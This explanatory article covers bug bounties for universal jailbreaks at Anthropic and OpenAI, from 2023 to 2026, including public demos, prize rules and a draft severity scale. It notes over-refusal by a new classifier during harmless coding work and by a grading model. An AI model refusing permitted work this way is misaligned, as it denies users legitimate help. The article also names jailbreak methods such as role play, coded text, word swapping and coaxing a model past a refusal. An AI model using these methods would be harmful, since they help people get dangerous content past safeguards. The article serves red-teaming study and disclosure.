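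Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but she was right about the drawback. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle other ways of getting the same behaviour.

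It is also unclear how much the patch kept from attackers, because requests to Fable 5 that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

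## How did universal jailbreaks become something companies pay for?

OpenAI was thinking about paying people to attack its models before Albert posted his GPT-4 prompt. On 16 March 2023, about four hours before Albert's tweet, Greg Brockman wrote that the company was "considering starting a bounty program/network of red-teamers". Albert quoted the post in his newsletter.

OpenAI (2023) opened a bug bounty on 11 April that offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws, but nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote in the rules that model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. People could report them through a separate form, without a reward. Adversa published "Tom and Jerry" two days after the bounty opened, so its prompt was not eligible for a reward.

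OpenAI had a point, since jailbreaks are hard to fix permanently. But a company can also use a bounty to learn how hard its safeguards are to break. This can work even if some findings have no simple fix, as long as the bounty has a clear rule for who gets paid.

### Ten questions and one jailbreak

In August 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. The program counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

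Anthropic was already running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported, not quite accurately, that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic's new programme, run with the bug bounty company HackerOne, was for an unreleased safeguard, the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers.

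Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, an average of about 16 hours each, attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the prototype. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten of the set questions with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the result did not show that a usable system could resist attacks as well.

Anthropic had a reason to pay for this test. Its safety policy allowed it to release a model that could help people make CBRN weapons only if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Universal jailbreaks threaten those safeguards more than narrow ones do, because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker may need help with several of them.

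### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic next ran a public demo, from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get through eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried without passing any. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

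Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the entrant had fed the model parts of the answer to the last question and had substantially changed the prompt for some others. The other two got answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 it had not promised. The $20,000 prize went to a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, and the $10,000 prize to Valen Tagliabue.

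To count as universal, a jailbreak therefore had to get every answer with essentially the same prompt. Anthropic decided how much an attacker could change the prompt before it became a different one.

Some of the successful methods would have been familiar in 2023, including role play, coded text and swapping a dangerous word for a harmless one. Attacking the demo was easier than carrying out a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and updated the system.

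The grader, a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, also refused too often. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most people ran the grader again, and Anthropic estimated that a better one would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That programme ended within the month, and its participants moved to another for the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had found on social media or public forums.

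### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak can tell you

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran another outside bounty, this time on the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

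A thousand hours is a short test for universal jailbreaks. The February demo produced one in about 3,700 hours. If people find them at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/3,700). A system only as strong as the one in the demo would therefore pass a 1,000-hour test about 76% of the time, and would get through the 3,000 hours of the first bounty about 44% of the time.

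This calculation is rough because it takes its rate from a single success and treats all hours as equal, though the tests differed in their subjects, rules and participants. Still, it suggests that a bounty without a winner is fairly weak evidence unless it runs for many thousands of hours. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A few days later, it added that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

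### The argument over Fable 5

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said were the model's hidden instructions.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

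Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny had apparently got the model to produce things it was trained to refuse, which is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon. But Anthropic had used the word more loosely in its launch post, contrasting universal jailbreaks with "more minor jailbreaks" that work only in limited contexts.

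Screenshots on several topics couldn't show that the jailbreak was universal, and Adversa's 2023 post had the same weakness. The launch post defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets a person use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". That is a much higher standard than a test of ten questions, and no short list of questions can fully test for it.

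### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It did not say in the announcement whether or how much it would pay. It also published a draft scale for rating these jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic gets a first rating by adding up scores on four axes:

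- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

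Universality is therefore a matter of degree on this scale. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however many questions it unlocks. Albert had defended his own prompts on similar grounds in 2023.

Anthropic illustrated the point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, because nobody could assume another tool would find it. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

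A narrow jailbreak can still get a high rating because Anthropic may raise the initial rating, though not lower it. It may do so, for example, if a narrow or unreliable technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. A bounty only for universal jailbreaks would not pay for a narrow one, even if it revealed such a flaw.

A technique can score zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which lowers its severity rating. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but other attackers may find the same technique on their own.

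According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. A shared scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was.

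### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI started paying for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, more than two years after ruling out such payments. Its bounties cover biological risks, and the first two also covered chemical risks.

| Announced | System | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
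| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 |

The first bounty, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered a reward for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions from a clean chat. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) keeps that condition but has five questions and no fixed prize for using several prompts. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

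Halving the number of questions from ten to five could greatly improve a technique's chance of clearing them all. If a technique has an 80% chance of working on each question, independent of the others, its chance of clearing all ten is about 11%, and its chance of clearing all five is about 33%.

This assumes that the questions are equally hard, that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another, and that the attacker gets one try at each. These assumptions are probably not exactly true. The same safeguards protect every answer, so a technique that gets past them once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where a technique works on either all the questions or none, its chance of success is 80% whether there are five questions or ten.

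Retries matter even more. With three independent tries at each question, the same technique would succeed on all ten about 92% of the time, and OpenAI's announcements set no limit on attempts. The five questions for GPT-5.5 may also have been harder than the earlier ten. So the shorter list doesn't show that OpenAI made the prize easier to win.

Both companies still decline to pay for most jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its occasional private campaigns. It might pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI used almost the same test to exclude jailbreaks in 2023. Under rules dated May 2026, Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for security flaws and asks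 people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address.

### Invitations, secrecy and unpublished results

The best argument for these bounties is that they find weaknesses other tests miss. Anthropic's automated test of its classifiers couldn't show whether a determined person would find a universal jailbreak. The public demo showed within a week that someone could. A bounty also gives people a reason to report dangerous jailbreaks to the company first, as Frase had urged in 2023.

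One objection is that most of the programmes are open only to people the companies choose. The open demo produced a universal jailbreak when the earlier invited group had not. This supports Albert's case for public jailbreaking only weakly, because the two groups attacked under different conditions. Anthropic said it used invitations so that it could give participants timely feedback. A better reason applies in biology, where a public contest with a grader could help someone with bad intentions learn which answers are good. But Anthropic accepted a similar risk with chemical weapons in February 2025, so invitations are not strictly necessary.

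The current secrecy rules are harder to defend. Moussouris criticised the non-disclosure terms of OpenAI's first bounty in 2023, telling TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed. She also argued that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix. OpenAI's agreements for its biology bounties cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless, but the public could safely learn that someone had found one, how long it took and whether OpenAI had fixed it. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to agree on the timing with them. A similar rule could work for jailbreaks if researchers left out the prompts.

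Because of this secrecy, outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's bounties. The company does not appear to have announced whether anyone has won. It may have raised the prize because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because the earlier bounties had been useful enough to expand. Anthropic has been much more open, particularly about the demo, for which it published the number of participants, the hours they spent, the winners and the flaws in its grader.

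A bounty also doesn't oblige a company to act on the reports it receives. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even so, he finds that they dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee any action.

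According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who had worked with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer further reports. The complaint dates from December 2026 and is one person's account.

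Prizes for universal jailbreaks are still smaller than those for the most serious software flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for a security vulnerability to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times what it offers for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons. The jailbreak prize appears not to have changed since July.
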